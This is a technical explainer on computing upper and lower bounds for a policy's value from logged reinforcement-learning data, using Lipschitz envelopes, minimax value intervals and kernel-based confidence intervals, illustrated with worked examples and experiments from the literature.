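At x = 0, both bounds converge to 2, the solution of q = 1 + 0.5q. At x = 1, the upper bound u equals half of Q_up(0.5). The record at 0 limits the value at 0.5 to at most 2 + 2 × 0.5 = 3, and the record at 1 limits it to at most u + 1. The smaller limit is u + 1, so u = ½(u + 1), which gives u = 1. The lower bound ℓ equals half of Q_low(0.5). The record at 0 gives the higher lower limit, 2 − 1 = 1, so ℓ = 0.5.

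Now take x = 0.75, where the dataset has no record:

Q_up(0.75) = min(2 + 1.5, 1 + 0.5) = 1.5

Q_low(0.75) = max(2 − 1.5, 0.5 − 0.5) = 0.5

The bracket is [0.5, 1.5]. Suppose a third record arrives: at x = 0.5, the reward is 0.5 and the cart moves to 0. Running the algorithm from the start gives:

| Round | Upper bounds at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Lower bounds at 0, 0.5 and 1 | Bracket at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
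| start | 2, 2, 1 | 2, 0, −1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 | 2, 1.5, 1 | 2, 1.5, 0.5 | 1.0 to 1.5 |
| 2 | 2, 1.5, 0.75 | 2, 1.5, 0.75 | 1.0 to 1.25 |

Further rounds change nothing. The new record determines the value at 0.5 exactly, because the cart moves from there to 0, where the value is already known. This also determines the value at 1, because the cart moves from 1 to 0.5. The record therefore tightens the bounds at x = 0.75 in two ways, by adding a nearby point at 0.5 and by improving the bounds at 1.

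### The gap and the covering radius

The gap depends on how far a state-action pair can be from the nearest record. The largest such distance over the whole space is the covering radius, ε. If g is the largest gap at any record, then the gap anywhere else is at most g + 2ηε, because each envelope can move away from the nearest record at a rate of η. The gap at a record is γ times the gap at the next pair, so g ≤ γ(g + 2ηε). Solving this and adding 2ηε gives Tang and colleagues' bound:

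gap ≤ 2η/(1−γ) × ε

For the two records on the line, ε is 0.5 and the bound is 4, although the widest actual gap is 1. For the three records, ε is 0.25, the bound is 2 and the widest actual gap is 0.5. The formula is loose partly because it assumes every pair is as badly covered as the worst one. For a policy that starts at x = 0, the single record there gives the value exactly, however few records the rest of the track has.

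More data reduce the covering radius slowly when the space has many dimensions. The radius shrinks roughly like n^(−1/D) for n records in a space of D dimensions, so halving it takes 2^D times as many records. That is 2 times as many in one dimension, 64 times in six and about a million times in twenty. Data from a system with many variables often vary in only a few independent directions, and D then counts only those. Tang and colleagues point out that a smaller class of functions would give a narrower interval but would be less likely to contain the true Q-function.

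### Experiments

Tang and colleagues tested the algorithm on three simulated problems. Comparing every record with every other takes on the order of n² calculations per round, so they used a random subset of 500 records in each round. Ignoring records can only loosen the envelopes, so the bounds remain valid.

| Problem | State and action | Data | γ | η |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | one number each | 30 runs of 100 steps | 0.95 | 2 |
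| Pendulum | three numbers; a force between −2 and 2 | 30 runs of 100 steps | 0.95 | 10 |
| HIV treatment | six patient indicators; four drug choices | 50 runs of 30 steps | 0.75 | 40 |

In the synthetic problem, the rewards were derived from a Q-function chosen in advance, so the true value and a valid η were both known. The bounds contained the true value function and were tighter near the records. In all three problems the bounds narrowed as the data grew, and subsets of 500 gave nearly the same bounds as the full data.

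For the pendulum, they also report the lower bound as a share of the true policy value, next to a 95% lower bound from importance sampling:

| Runs | Lipschitz lower bound | Importance-sampling lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.13 | −0.009 |
| 4 | 0.34 | −0.003 |
| 10 | 0.70 | −0.001 |
| 30 | 0.85 | −0.0003 |

With 30 runs, the lower end of the bracket is therefore 15% below the true value. The importance-sampling bound stays near zero because the weights of almost all runs shrink to nearly zero over 100 steps. However, that bound does not depend on smoothness, while the Lipschitz bound is valid only if η is large enough.

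That condition has weaker support in the pendulum and HIV problems. For the pendulum, Tang and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate Q^π, measured distances between its internal features, and set η to about twice the size of the weights in its last layer. Both the distance and the constant therefore depend on a fitted Q-function, which can be wrong where data are missing. For HIV treatment, they chose a low discount factor, γ = 0.75, to get a reasonable value of η. The effective horizon is then only four steps. The behavior policy was also a randomized version of the evaluated policy, so the data covered the evaluated policy relatively well.

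### Choosing η

If η is too small, the envelopes may not contain the true value, and if it is too large, they are wider than necessary. No dataset determines the right η. On the track, for example, a function with an arbitrarily steep spike at x = 0.75 satisfies the Bellman equation at the first two records just as well as a function without the spike, because neither record starts or ends there. Tang and colleagues prove more generally that if two different functions fit the records, then other functions with arbitrarily large Lipschitz constants also fit them.

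A small η can conflict with the data. With η = 1, the first two records give upper bounds of 1.75 at x = 0 and 0.5 at x = 1, and lower bounds of 2 and 0.75 at the same points. The lower envelope is then 0.5 above the upper one along the whole track. No function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can satisfy the Bellman equation at both records, so η = 1 is too small. If the envelopes cross, Tang and colleagues' algorithm multiplies η by 1.1 and starts again.

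A value of η that passes the check may still be too small. Here is the two-record bracket at x = 0.75 for several values:

| η | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 0.75 (crossed) |
| 4/3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | −0.25 | 2.25 |

With η = 4/3, the envelopes touch without crossing, so the check passes and the value appears to be known exactly at every position. At x = 0.5 both envelopes give 1.33, but the third record shows that the true value there is 1.5, so the narrowest bracket that passes the check is the least reliable.

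Knowledge of the environment can give an upper limit on η. If the reward changes by at most L_r per unit of distance, and the next state by at most L_T, then one Bellman update turns a function with slope at most L into one with slope at most L_r + γL_T L. Repeating the update gives a limit of L_r/(1−γL_T) if γL_T is below 1. Tang and colleagues prove this limit for Q* and for policies that choose actions the same way in every state. *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a limit of the same form for Q* by showing that value iteration keeps every estimate Lipschitz.

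The limit can be large or may not exist. With γ = 0.95 and L_r = 1, it is 20 if L_T is 1 and 400 if L_T is 1.05, and there is no limit if L_T is 1.06. The limit also does not cover every target policy. For example, a policy that repairs a machine only when wear passes a threshold can make Q^π jump at that threshold, and then no η is large enough. Q* avoids this problem because the optimal policy switches actions only where the two actions are equally good.

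Tang and colleagues suggest estimating L_r and L_T from the steepest changes between pairs of records, but warn that these estimates tend to be too low. On the track, the first two records give L_r = 1 and L_T = 0.5, so the formula gives η = 4/3, the value that produced the false certainty above. Adding the third record raises L_T to 1 and η to 2.

### Random outcomes

Lipschitz value iteration requires a deterministic environment, which excludes most records of patients, customers and markets. In the factory log, the only record of running a worn machine has a lucky reward of 6. The method would treat that reward as exact, so the upper and lower bounds for never repairing a worn machine would both satisfy q = 6 + 0.8q. Both bounds would equal 30 for any η, but the true value is 0.

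With more records, the randomness can show up as a conflict. Suppose two records 0.01 apart lead to the same next state, but one has a reward of 6 and the other −2. A function that fits both must change by 8 over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 800. If the data determine the value of the next state exactly, the envelopes cross for every η below 800, and the check rejects those values. If the next state's value is poorly known, the envelopes can be too far apart to cross, and the check fails to detect the conflict. An η of 800 or more would make the envelopes extremely wide.

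### Earlier bounds from artificial trajectories

Bounds from smoothness are about a decade older than Lipschitz value iteration. In *Inferring bounds on the performance of a control policy*, Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2009) bounded a policy's total reward over a fixed number of steps in a deterministic environment. They assumed that the rewards, transitions and policy are Lipschitz, instead of assuming this directly about the Q-function.

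Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues (2012), in *Batch mode reinforcement learning based on the synthesis of artificial trajectories*, describe how it works. They join T separate records into one artificial trajectory. Usually a record does not begin where the previous one ended, so the trajectory contains jumps. The policy's true total reward differs from the trajectory's total by at most the sum of the jump lengths, each multiplied by a constant. For a jump with N steps remaining, the constant is

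L_r × (1 + c + c² + … + c^(N−1)), with c = L_T(1 + L_π)

where L_π is the Lipschitz constant of the policy. Subtracting the penalties gives a lower bound and adding them gives an upper bound.

In the example with three records on the track, suppose a cart starts at 0.75 and runs for two undiscounted steps, with L_r = 2, L_T = 1 and L_π = 0. The constant for the first jump is 2 × (1 + 1) = 4. One artificial trajectory jumps to the record at 0.5, collects 0.5, lands exactly at 0 and collects 1. Its total is 1.5 and its penalty is 4 × 0.25 = 1, so the true total is between 0.5 and 2.5. Another jumps to the record at 1, collects nothing, lands at 0.5 and collects 0.5. Its penalty is also 1, which gives a range of −0.5 to 1.5. The true total lies in both ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 1.5. No other combination of records narrows this range.

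With n records there are n^T artificial trajectories, but a shortest-path algorithm finds the best one in time proportional to T × n². The gap shrinks in proportion to the covering radius. When c exceeds 1, however, the penalties grow quickly with the horizon. For c = 1.5 and ten remaining steps, the constant is about 113 times L_r.

Fonteneau and colleagues also used the bounds to choose actions. In a simulated task, a robot had to reach a goal without crossing a puddle where rewards were very low. When they removed the records with very low rewards from the data, a standard method based on fitted Q-functions sent the robot through the puddle. The action sequence with the highest lower bound still took it around. In another task, which had 125 action sequences, they ruled out any sequence whose upper bound was below another's lower bound, and collected new records where they expected these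 bounds to narrow most. With 40 records, they narrowed the candidates as far as uniform sampling did with 80.

These bounds are not the tightest that the assumptions allow. In *Min Max Generalization for Two-stage Deterministic Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, Fonteneau, Ernst and colleagues (2012) studied the exact worst case, which is the lowest total reward in any environment that matches the records and respects the Lipschitz constants. They proved that computing it is NP-hard even for two steps, so there is probably no efficient exact method. They also found two approximations that are quick to compute and always at least as tight as the lower bound from artificial trajectories. Tang and colleagues avoid this difficulty by limiting only the slope of Q, which gives the simple minimum and maximum formulas.

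*Model-Free Monte Carlo-like Policy Evaluation* (Fonteneau, Murphy and colleagues, 2010) handles random environments by averaging the total rewards of several artificial trajectories, using each record at most once. It bounds the bias and variance of this average but does not give an envelope. More trajectories average out more of the randomness, but they use up the nearby records and force longer jumps between records. In simulations with 10,000 records and 15 steps, the estimates got worse once the number of trajectories passed a certain point.

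### Actions that never appear in the log

Smoothness also helps in one-step decisions, such as choosing a news article for a visitor, when the behavior policy never takes some action in some situations. More data from the same policy would not show how that action performs there. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the target policy's value into two parts. They use importance weights to estimate the part from situations where the behavior policy sometimes takes the target policy's action. They bound the rest by assuming that the average outcome of an action changes by at most L per unit of distance between situations.

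Suppose doctors prescribe a drug only to patients up to the age of 60, outcomes lie between 0 and 1, and the average outcome at 60 is 0.5. If the average changes by at most 0.01 per year of age, then at 75 it is between 0.35 and 0.65. If a new policy would treat 75-year-olds and they make up a fifth of all patients, they add 0.06 to the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the policy's value. Without the smoothness assumption, they would add 0.2.

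The formula is the envelope formula of Tang and colleagues with γ = 0, except that Khan and colleagues replace each observed outcome with a fitted average, which lets them handle random outcomes. The formula needs no iteration. Bounds between two situations without data are redundant, because by the triangle inequality the direct bound from a situation with data is at least as tight. The formula takes on the order of n² operations, while a general-purpose solver could take on the order of n⁵.

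However, the intervals include no margin for errors in the fitted averages, and they are valid in the limit of large samples, up to an arbitrarily small allowance. Khan and colleagues show that the mean squared error of each endpoint falls no faster than about n^(−2/(D+2)), which makes standard confidence intervals unsuitable. With eight covariates (D = 8), halving the typical error takes about a thousand times as much data.

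They tested this on a yeast classification dataset with eight covariates, which they converted into a decision problem with four actions. Coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true value to within 0.01, increased with the sample size:

| Assumption | 1,000 records | 5,000 records | 10,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| L = 2 | 60% | 86% | 10% |
| L = 3 | 65% | 90% | 97% |
| L = 5 | 71% | 93% | 98% |
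| outcomes between 0 and 1 only | 75% | 96% | 99% |

The last row uses no smoothness assumption and is true by construction, so it fails only because of estimation error. The drop for L = 2 occurs because the fitted averages were smooth enough for the interval to exist in 99.5% of the samples of 5,000 but in only 10.6% of the samples of 10,000. As on the track, a constant passed the check until there was enough data to reject it. The values of L that still pass are weak assumptions: with L = 5, two cases that differ by 0.2 in one covariate place no limit on each other's outcomes.

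Later work has focused on the missing margin for estimation error. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) computes the largest bias that a Lipschitz function could cause where data are missing and widens the confidence interval to account for it. In its simulations, a standard interval missed the true effect more often as overlap got worse, while the widened interval always contained the effect in the region without overlap. This perfect coverage suggests that the interval was wider than necessary. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) studies policies that shift a continuous treatment, such as a dose. It derives the tightest interval under a Lipschitz assumption and a simpler one that uses only the nearest point with adequate data, which makes standard statistical inference easier. It treats the region with adequate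 data as known, so its intervals omit uncertainty about where that region ends.

*DOLCE* (Tamano, 2025) replaces smoothness with a different assumption and keeps a single estimate. It uses earlier observations of the same person. A clinic may never give a drug to patients with today's symptoms, but it may have given it to patients who had similar symptoms last month. The estimate is unbiased if, for a given action and given symptoms last month, the outcome model's error does not depend on today's symptoms. The log is not enough to fully test this condition for symptoms where the action was never taken.

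Such one-step bounds remain difficult to extend to long sequences with random transitions. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for data with missing or thin overlap, lists bounds for whole trajectories as an open problem. Lipschitz value iteration and the bounds from artificial trajectories cover whole trajectories, but only in deterministic environments.

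## Intervals from a class of candidate value functions

To handle random rewards and transitions as well, an evaluator needs another way to limit what the true Q-function could be. The usual choice is a class of candidate functions fixed in advance, such as all linear functions of some measured features, or all functions that a certain neural network can represent. The recipe has three steps:

1. Choose a class 𝒬 of candidate Q-functions that is wide enough to include Q^π.
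2. Discard every candidate that the data contradict.
3. Report the lowest and the highest starting value among the candidates that remain.

If Q^π is in the class and survives the second step, J(π) lies in the interval.

The test in the second step uses the Bellman error of a record, r + γq(s′,π) − q(s,a), where q(s′,π) is the average of q over the policy's actions at the next state. In a random environment, the Bellman error of Q^π is rarely zero on a single record, but it averages to zero at every state-action pair. Any weighted average of these errors over many records should therefore be close to zero, as long as the weights depend only on the state and action.

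In the factory example, a is the repair policy's value with a working machine and b is its value with a worn one. The true values are 20 and 15. Suppose the class contains every a from 10 to 30 and every b from 5 to 25. The average Bellman error is 6 − 0.6a + 0.4b over the working-machine records and −1 + 0.8a − b over the repair records. Working machines make up about two thirds of the log and repairs one third, so the average over the whole log is (55 − 2a − b)/15. Requiring this average to be zero leaves only the candidates with 2a + b = 55. Since b is between 5 and 25, a must be between 15 and 25, which halves the interval for the policy value. A second test that uses only the repair records requires b = 0.8a − 1, and only the true pair, 20 and 15, passes both tests.

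The candidates that pass the first test also show why this interval can be narrower than one computed from bounds at every state. Suppose the factory starts with two working machines and a worn one. The average value per machine is (2a + b)/3, which is 18⅓ for every surviving candidate. The separate bounds are 15 to 25 for a and 5 to 25 for b, and averaging them over the three machines gives 11⅔ to 25. This range is too wide because the candidate with the highest b has the lowest a, so no candidate reaches both upper bounds. Upper-lower value iteration combines separate worst cases in this way at every step.

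For Lipschitz functions, a single function reaches all the upper bounds at once, because the pointwise maximum of two Lipschitz functions is again Lipschitz and still satisfies the Bellman inequality at the records. This argument does not apply to linear functions, since the pointwise maximum of two linear functions is generally not linear.

### The minimax value interval

Jiang and Huang (2020), in *Minimax Value Interval for Off-Policy Evaluation and Policy Optimization*, combine the starting value and the test in one formula:

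L(w,q) = q(s₀,π) + E_w[r + γq(s′,π) − q(s,a)]

Here s₀ is the starting state, w gives a weight to each state-action pair, and E_w is the average over the data after multiplying each record by its weight. The formula takes a candidate's starting value and corrects it by a weighted average of its Bellman errors. With unlimited data, two facts hold:

- **L(w,Q^π) = J(π) for every w.** The Bellman errors of Q^π average to zero at every pair, so the weights have nothing to multiply.
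- **L(w_π,q) = J(π) for every q**, where w_π is the policy's expected discounted number of visits to a pair divided by the pair's share of the data. These weights make the data look like the policy's own runs. Along such a run, the discounted Bellman errors add up to the total reward minus q(s₀,π), because every later value of q appears once with a plus and once with a minus. Adding q(s₀,π) leaves the total reward.

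The first fact gives an interval. If Q^π is in 𝒬, then J(π) = L(w,Q^π) lies between the minimum and maximum of L(w,q) over q in 𝒬. This holds for any w, so a bad choice of weights widens the interval but doesn't invalidate it. The bounds also hold if Q^π is only in the convex hull of 𝒬, the set of all weighted averages of its members, because L is linear in q apart from a constant, and averaging candidates cannot push L beyond its extremes over 𝒬.

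For the factory's repair policy, with the same class as before, different weights give:

| Weight on working-machine records | Weight on repair records | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 to 30 |
| 5 | 5 | 13.3 to 26.7 |
| 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 to 25 |
| 5.36 | 4.29 | 20 to 20 |

Zero weights ignore the data. Equal weights of 7.5 reproduce the result of the single test above, and the last row uses w_π.

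An evaluator does not know w_π, so Jiang and Huang search a class 𝒲 of weight functions for the lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound:

upper = min over w of max over q of L(w,q)

lower = max over w of min over q of L(w,q)

A richer 𝒲 makes the interval tighter because the search can get closer to w_π, where L no longer depends on q. With finite data, 𝒲 must be limited because a very flexible weight function would fit the noise.

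Earlier methods used the same ingredients to produce a single estimate. Some learned the weights and used the rewards only at the end, while others learned a Q-function and used the starting state only at the end. These methods' error guarantees also imply intervals, but Jiang and Huang prove that their own intervals are never wider.

### Why the two ends can swap

The second fact gives another interval. If w_π is in 𝒲, then for any q, J(π) lies between the minimum and the maximum of L(w,q) over 𝒲. Searching over q for the tightest version gives

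upper = min over q of max over w of L(w,q)

lower = max over q of min over w of L(w,q)

These are the earlier expressions with the roles of w and q exchanged. When both classes are convex, meaning that they contain all averages of their members, the minimum over w of the maximum over q equals the maximum over q of the minimum over w. The upper bound under a correct value class therefore equals the lower bound under a correct weight class.

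Jiang and Huang compute two numbers. Which one is the upper bound depends on which class is correct, so they report the smaller as the lower bound and the larger as the upper bound. The interval is valid if either class is correct, and its ends coincide if both are.

The factory example illustrates all four cases. A correct value class lets a and b vary separately, as above. An incorrect class requires them to be equal, with a common value between 10 and 30, so it cannot represent the true values, 20 and 15. For the weights, suppose the evaluator specifies a range for the share of discounted time the repair policy spends running a working machine. The true share is 5/7, or about 71%.

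| Value class | Share allowed by the weight class | Min over w, max over q | Max over w, min over q |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | 60% to 80% (correct) | 20 | 20 |
| correct | 33% to 67% (wrong) | 26.7 | 13.3 |
| wrong | 60% to 80% (correct) | 16 | 23 |
| wrong | 33% to 67% (wrong) | 6.7 | 18.3 |

The ends have swapped in both the third and last rows. The interval in the third row contains the true value of 20, but the interval in the last row, from 6.7 to 18.3, misses the true value. The order of the ends identifies the incorrect class only if the other class is correct, and the output doesn't show whether it is. Jiang and Huang leave open whether any method can produce an interval that is always valid and merely widens as both classes get worse.

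Poor coverage makes any weight class wrong. If the data omit a state-action pair that the policy visits, w_π does not exist, because computing it would require dividing by zero. The validity of the interval then depends entirely on the value class.

Neural networks do not form convex classes, so the two intervals are no longer mirror images. Jiang and Huang show that swapping the ends then gives a narrower interval, but it requires Q^π itself to be in 𝒬, not just in its convex hull. In one of their examples, Q^π is the average of the only two candidates and the narrower interval misses the true value.

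### The CartPole experiment

Jiang and Huang tested the swap on CartPole, a simulated task in which a program balances a pole on a moving cart. They made the reward depend on the pole's angle and added a little noise to the motion. They used 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps as data and set γ = 0.99. The behavior and target policies differed in how randomly they chose between actions. Separate neural networks represented q and w.

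They then varied the size of the q network and kept everything else fixed. With small networks, the ends of the interval were in the order that a poor value class produces. The ends swapped as the network grew.

Training the two networks against each other was unstable, so Jiang and Huang loosened the problem. For the upper bound, they set the weight of every record with a negative Bellman error to zero. This can only raise the bound, so the bound stays valid, but the weight can now depend on a record's outcome as well as its state and action. In a random environment, the weight can then be concentrated on lucky outcomes. They could also run the original version on Taxi, a task with 2,000 states and 6 actions, and there the loosened version gave wider intervals even with plenty of data.

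With small datasets, the CartPole interval was too narrow and often missed the true value. Jiang and Huang fixed this by bootstrapping. They sampled the records with replacement to create 20 datasets of the original size, computed the interval on each, and kept the highest upper bound and the lowest lower bound. The resulting interval contained the true value every time and was only moderately wider, especially with large datasets. They report averages over ten runs, which is weak evidence of high reliability, because an interval that misses the true value one time in five would still contain it in all ten runs about 11% of the time.

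### Misspecification intervals and confidence intervals

The failures at small samples are expected, because the derivation assumes unlimited data. The minimax value interval is a misspecification interval. Its width measures how badly one of the two classes fits, so collecting more data does not remove it. A confidence interval instead accounts for the chance that the sample is unrepresentative, and its width should shrink as the data grow.

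Treating a misspecification interval as a confidence interval can mislead an evaluator, as the never-repair policy shows. If both classes are very flexible, the search matches the policy's visits exactly by putting a weight of 40,000 on the log's one lucky record of running a worn machine. L is then 30 for every candidate, so the two ends of the interval meet at 30, although the true value is 10. Jiang and Huang point out that the ends always meet when the classes are unrestricted and every pair has at least one record, and they suggest bootstrapping or penalizing extreme weights.

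Bootstrapping would help here, because at least one of 20 resamples of the log would almost certainly omit the lucky record. The combined interval would then run from 3⅓ to 30, the same range that upper-lower value iteration gives when it ignores that record. Bootstrapping helps less if the log contains several lucky records, because a resample rarely omits them all.

### The kernel Bellman loss

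*Non-asymptotic Confidence Intervals of Off-policy Evaluation* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2021) adds an explicit margin for sampling error. This margin is valid at any sample size, unlike asymptotic margins, which are correct only in the limit of large samples.

These methods need a measure of how far a candidate is from satisfying the Bellman equation. The average squared Bellman error is a poor one because it penalizes even the true Q-function for randomness in the environment. When someone runs a worn machine, for example, the random reward alone gives the true Q-function Bellman errors of 6 and −2, and their expected square is 12.

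The kernel Bellman loss avoids this by multiplying the errors of different records. Write xᵢ for the state-action pair of record i and eᵢ for its Bellman error under the candidate q. A kernel k(x,x′) is a similarity score between two pairs, for example one that falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The loss is

loss(q) = √( (1/n²) × the sum over all i and j of eᵢ k(xᵢ,xⱼ) eⱼ )

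If two similar pairs both have positive errors, their product is positive and raises the loss. Random errors are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other. With 100 records of one pair, every similarity is 1 and the loss is the size of the average error, which tends to zero for the true function as records accumulate. The loss also equals the largest weighted average of the errors over all weight functions whose norm, as defined by the kernel, is at most 1. Computing it therefore applies a family of the earlier tests at once.

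Feng and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss of Q^π is at most

ε = √(2c ln(2/δ)/n)

where c is the largest possible value of a squared Bellman error of Q^π times the kernel. If rewards are at most r_max in size and the kernel is at most 1, then c is at most 4r_max²/(1−γ)². The candidates with a loss of at most ε form a confidence set, which contains Q^π with probability at least 1 − δ if Q^π is in 𝒬.

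The data assumption is mild. Each reward and next state must follow the environment's true probabilities, given the state, the action and all earlier records. The states and actions can come from any source, including several unknown policies or one that changed in response to earlier results, and the records need not be independent. The proof works because the Bellman error of Q^π averages zero at each new record, whatever came before. This assumption makes the interval valid but not necessarily tight. If the dataset is a single state and action repeated n times, the interval might never shrink as n grows.

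### Primal and dual bounds

The upper end of the primal bound is the maximum starting value over all q in 𝒬 with a loss of at most ε, and the lower end is the minimum. If 𝒬 is a ball in a function space defined by a second kernel, this is a convex problem with one unknown per record, which takes a lot of computation for large datasets. The search must also find the exact maximum, because stopping early gives an upper bound that is too low and may be invalid.

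The dual bound avoids this problem by searching over weights. For any weight function w,

upper(w) = max over q of L(w,q) + ε‖w‖

lower(w) = min over q of L(w,q) − ε‖w‖

where ‖w‖ is the size of w under the kernel's norm and L uses the actual records. This is the first interval of Jiang and Huang plus a margin for sampling error. On finite data, L(w,Q^π) differs from J(π) by the weighted average of the Bellman errors of Q^π. That average is at most ‖w‖ times the loss of Q^π, and therefore at most ε‖w‖ with high probability. The margin covers all weight functions together, so an evaluator can choose w after seeing the data and stop the search at any time. A poor w gives a wider interval that is still valid.

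In the factory log example, the margin can be computed with δ = 0.05, a kernel that is 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise, and a value class of all functions between −10 and 30. Rewards are at most 6, so c is at most 3,600, and ε is about 1.49 for 12,000 records. The repair policy's weights, 5.36 and 4.29, have a size of 6.86, so the margin is 10.2 and the interval runs from 9.8 to 30.2.

For the never-repair policy, the weights that matched its visits include the 40,000, which would now produce a margin of about 60,000. Giving the lucky record no weight is much better. The value of a worn machine is then unrestricted within the class, so the range is 3⅓ to 30 instead of a falsely certain 30, and a margin of 3.7 widens it to between −0.4 and 33.7.

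The repair policy's interval is wide for such a good log, mainly because c is set for the largest possible error at every record. With a hundred times as many records, the interval's margin would be about 1.

Both bounds require a restricted class 𝒬. Feng and colleagues prove that if the class is unrestricted, the interval is infinite unless the log contains practically every state in which the policy might start. They also note that data cannot confirm that Q^π is in 𝒬. But if every candidate's loss exceeds ε, an evaluator can reject the class, and the probability of rejecting a correct class is at most δ. This test is the counterpart of the check for crossing envelopes in the Lipschitz method. The evaluator may use the data to choose 𝒬, for instance by centering it on a fitted Q-function, but must choose the kernel for the weights independently of the data.

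### How wide the intervals are in practice

Feng and colleagues tested the dual bound on a pendulum, CartPole and a simulator of type 1 diabetes treatment. In each, the target policy was a less random version of the behavior policy. They set δ = 0.1, which allows an interval to miss the true value up to 10% of the time, and repeated each comparison 50 times.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Dual bound | always contained the true value |
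| Importance sampling with a finite-sample margin | much wider intervals |
| Bootstrapped fitted Q-evaluation | narrower intervals, but missed far more often than one time in ten, and in one benchmark every time |
| Earlier kernel method from 2020 | much wider intervals on the pendulum |

The earlier kernel method's threshold shrinks like n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many records. The new threshold shrinks like n^(−1/2), so halving it takes 4 times as many. In the pendulum experiments, the length of the interval also shrank at about the n^(−1/2) rate.

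The dual bound is very cautious. On the pendulum, it almost never missed the true value, even when δ was large. This is partly because of the worst-case c and partly because Feng and colleagues set the radius of 𝒬 to ten times the size of a fitted Q-function. To test the effect of the radius, they built a problem with a known Q^π and tried radii of 1, 10 and 100 times the size of Q^π. The radius had a strong effect with few records but much less from about 2,000 records on. The intervals were narrower when the behavior policy was closer to the target policy. Cutting the same number of records into shorter or longer runs made little difference.

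### Other ways to allow for sampling error

Dai, Nachum and colleagues (2020) developed CoinDICE for estimators that learn the weights w. As Feng and colleagues describe it, CoinDICE gives an asymptotic confidence interval and assumes independent records. With a few hundred records, an asymptotic interval may miss the true value more often than its stated failure rate. Successive records from one run are not independent, since each starts in the state where the previous one ended. Treating them as independent can overstate how much information they contain.

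Zanette and Wainwright (2022), in *Bellman Residual Orthogonalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, let the evaluator choose the tests. A test function f assigns a number between −1 and 1 to each state-action pair, and a candidate survives if, for every test function,

|average of f × Bellman error| ≤ √(average of f² + λ) × √(ρ/n)

Here ρ grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates and test functions, and λ is about ρ/n. The average of f² measures how much of the data a test uses, so each test's tolerance depends on its coverage. Suppose ρ = 5 and all values lie between −1 and 1. A test that uses only the 8,000 working-machine records requires their average error to be at most 0.025. A test that uses only the single record of running a worn machine allows an error of about 5.5, which is larger than any possible error, so that record can't rule out any candidate.

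The interval is valid even if Q^π is not in the class, as long as some candidate passes all the tests on average and has the correct starting value. Its width is at most about 2/(1−γ) × √(Kρ/n), where K measures the loss of precision from using another policy's data. If the tests include the ratio of the policy's visit frequencies to those in the data, the main term of K is the average of that ratio along the policy's own path. In the factory, this average is 1.01 for the repair policy and about 5,300 for the never-repair policy, so the bound on the width is at least 70 times as large for the never-repair policy.

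An evaluator who is unsure which set of tests to use can combine several, and K for the combined set is at most the smallest K among them. Each added test increases ρ slightly, which loosens all the others. For linear functions of d features, Zanette and Wainwright use only d tests, and solving a standard quadratic program gives each end of the interval. The theorem does not specify the constant in ρ, so computing a numerical interval requires choosing one.

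Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Distributional Shift-Aware Off-Policy Interval Estimation*, construct a single interval that accounts for both misspecification of the weight class and sampling error. They still assume that 𝒬 contains Q^π. Their condition on dependence between records is as mild as that of Feng and colleagues, but they treat the reward as a fixed function of state and action. A richer weight class reduces the width due to misspecification but increases the margin for sampling error, which has to cover every weight function in the class. They saw this tradeoff on CartPole as they added units to the weight network. For environments with continuous rewards and transitions, they instead use a kernel class, whose margin does not depend on the usual measures of complexity, and obtain a narrower interval. The margin still grows with the radius of the kernel class, so the evaluator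 has to choose it carefully.

Their second addition is a penalty, subtracted only from the lower bound, for weights far from 1. Such weights indicate that the policy visits different states and actions from those in the data. With a squared penalty, and before multiplication by a constant that the user chooses, the penalty is about 0.01 for the weights that match the repair policy's visits and about 5,300 for those that match the never-repair policy's visits. The search for the best lower bound will therefore not select the second set of weights, and the resulting bound will be looser. Since the penalty is never negative, subtracting it cannot make a valid lower bound invalid.

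## What the gap tells an evaluator

An interval for J(π) can be wide for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason. More records of the same kind would sometimes narrow it, but in other cases only different records or a stronger assumption would. A single-step decision is enough to show most of the causes.

### An action that nobody logged

A clinic chooses between treatments A and B and scores each outcome between 0 and 1. Its log contains only A, with an average score of 0.6. The target policy gives A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2, so its value is

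J = 0.8 × (mean of A) + 0.2 × (mean of B)

With 100 records and δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality puts the mean of A within 0.136 of the sample average. The mean of B could be anything from 0 to 1. The gap is therefore 0.8 × 0.272 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.42. With 10,000 records, the margin for A falls to 0.0136 and the gap to 0.22. The gap can never fall below 0.2, because B alone contributes that much.

If the evaluator assumes that the mean of B is within 0.1 of the mean of A, they can conclude that J is within 0.02 of the mean of A, whatever that mean is.

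| Records of A | Gap with no assumption about B | Gap if B is within 0.1 of A |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 10,000 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

At 10,000 records, the assumption reduces the gap from 0.22 to 0.07. None of that reduction comes from the data, because the log has no record of B that could support or contradict the assumption.

An evaluator can measure how much of a gap is sampling error by recomputing it on a quarter of the records. This doubles the Hoeffding margins, so the gap grows by the amount that sampling error contributed with all the records. Here, going from 10,000 records to 2,500 raises the gap from 0.222 to 0.243. Sampling error therefore accounts for about 0.02 of the original gap, and B accounts for the rest.

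A larger log can greatly narrow the gap for an action that is rarely logged, but not for one that is never logged. Suppose the clinic gives B to one patient in a thousand. With 10,000 patients, the log has about ten records of B, and the gap is 0.21 (with both margins holding together 95% of the time), barely smaller than with no records of B. With a million patients, the gap is 0.02.

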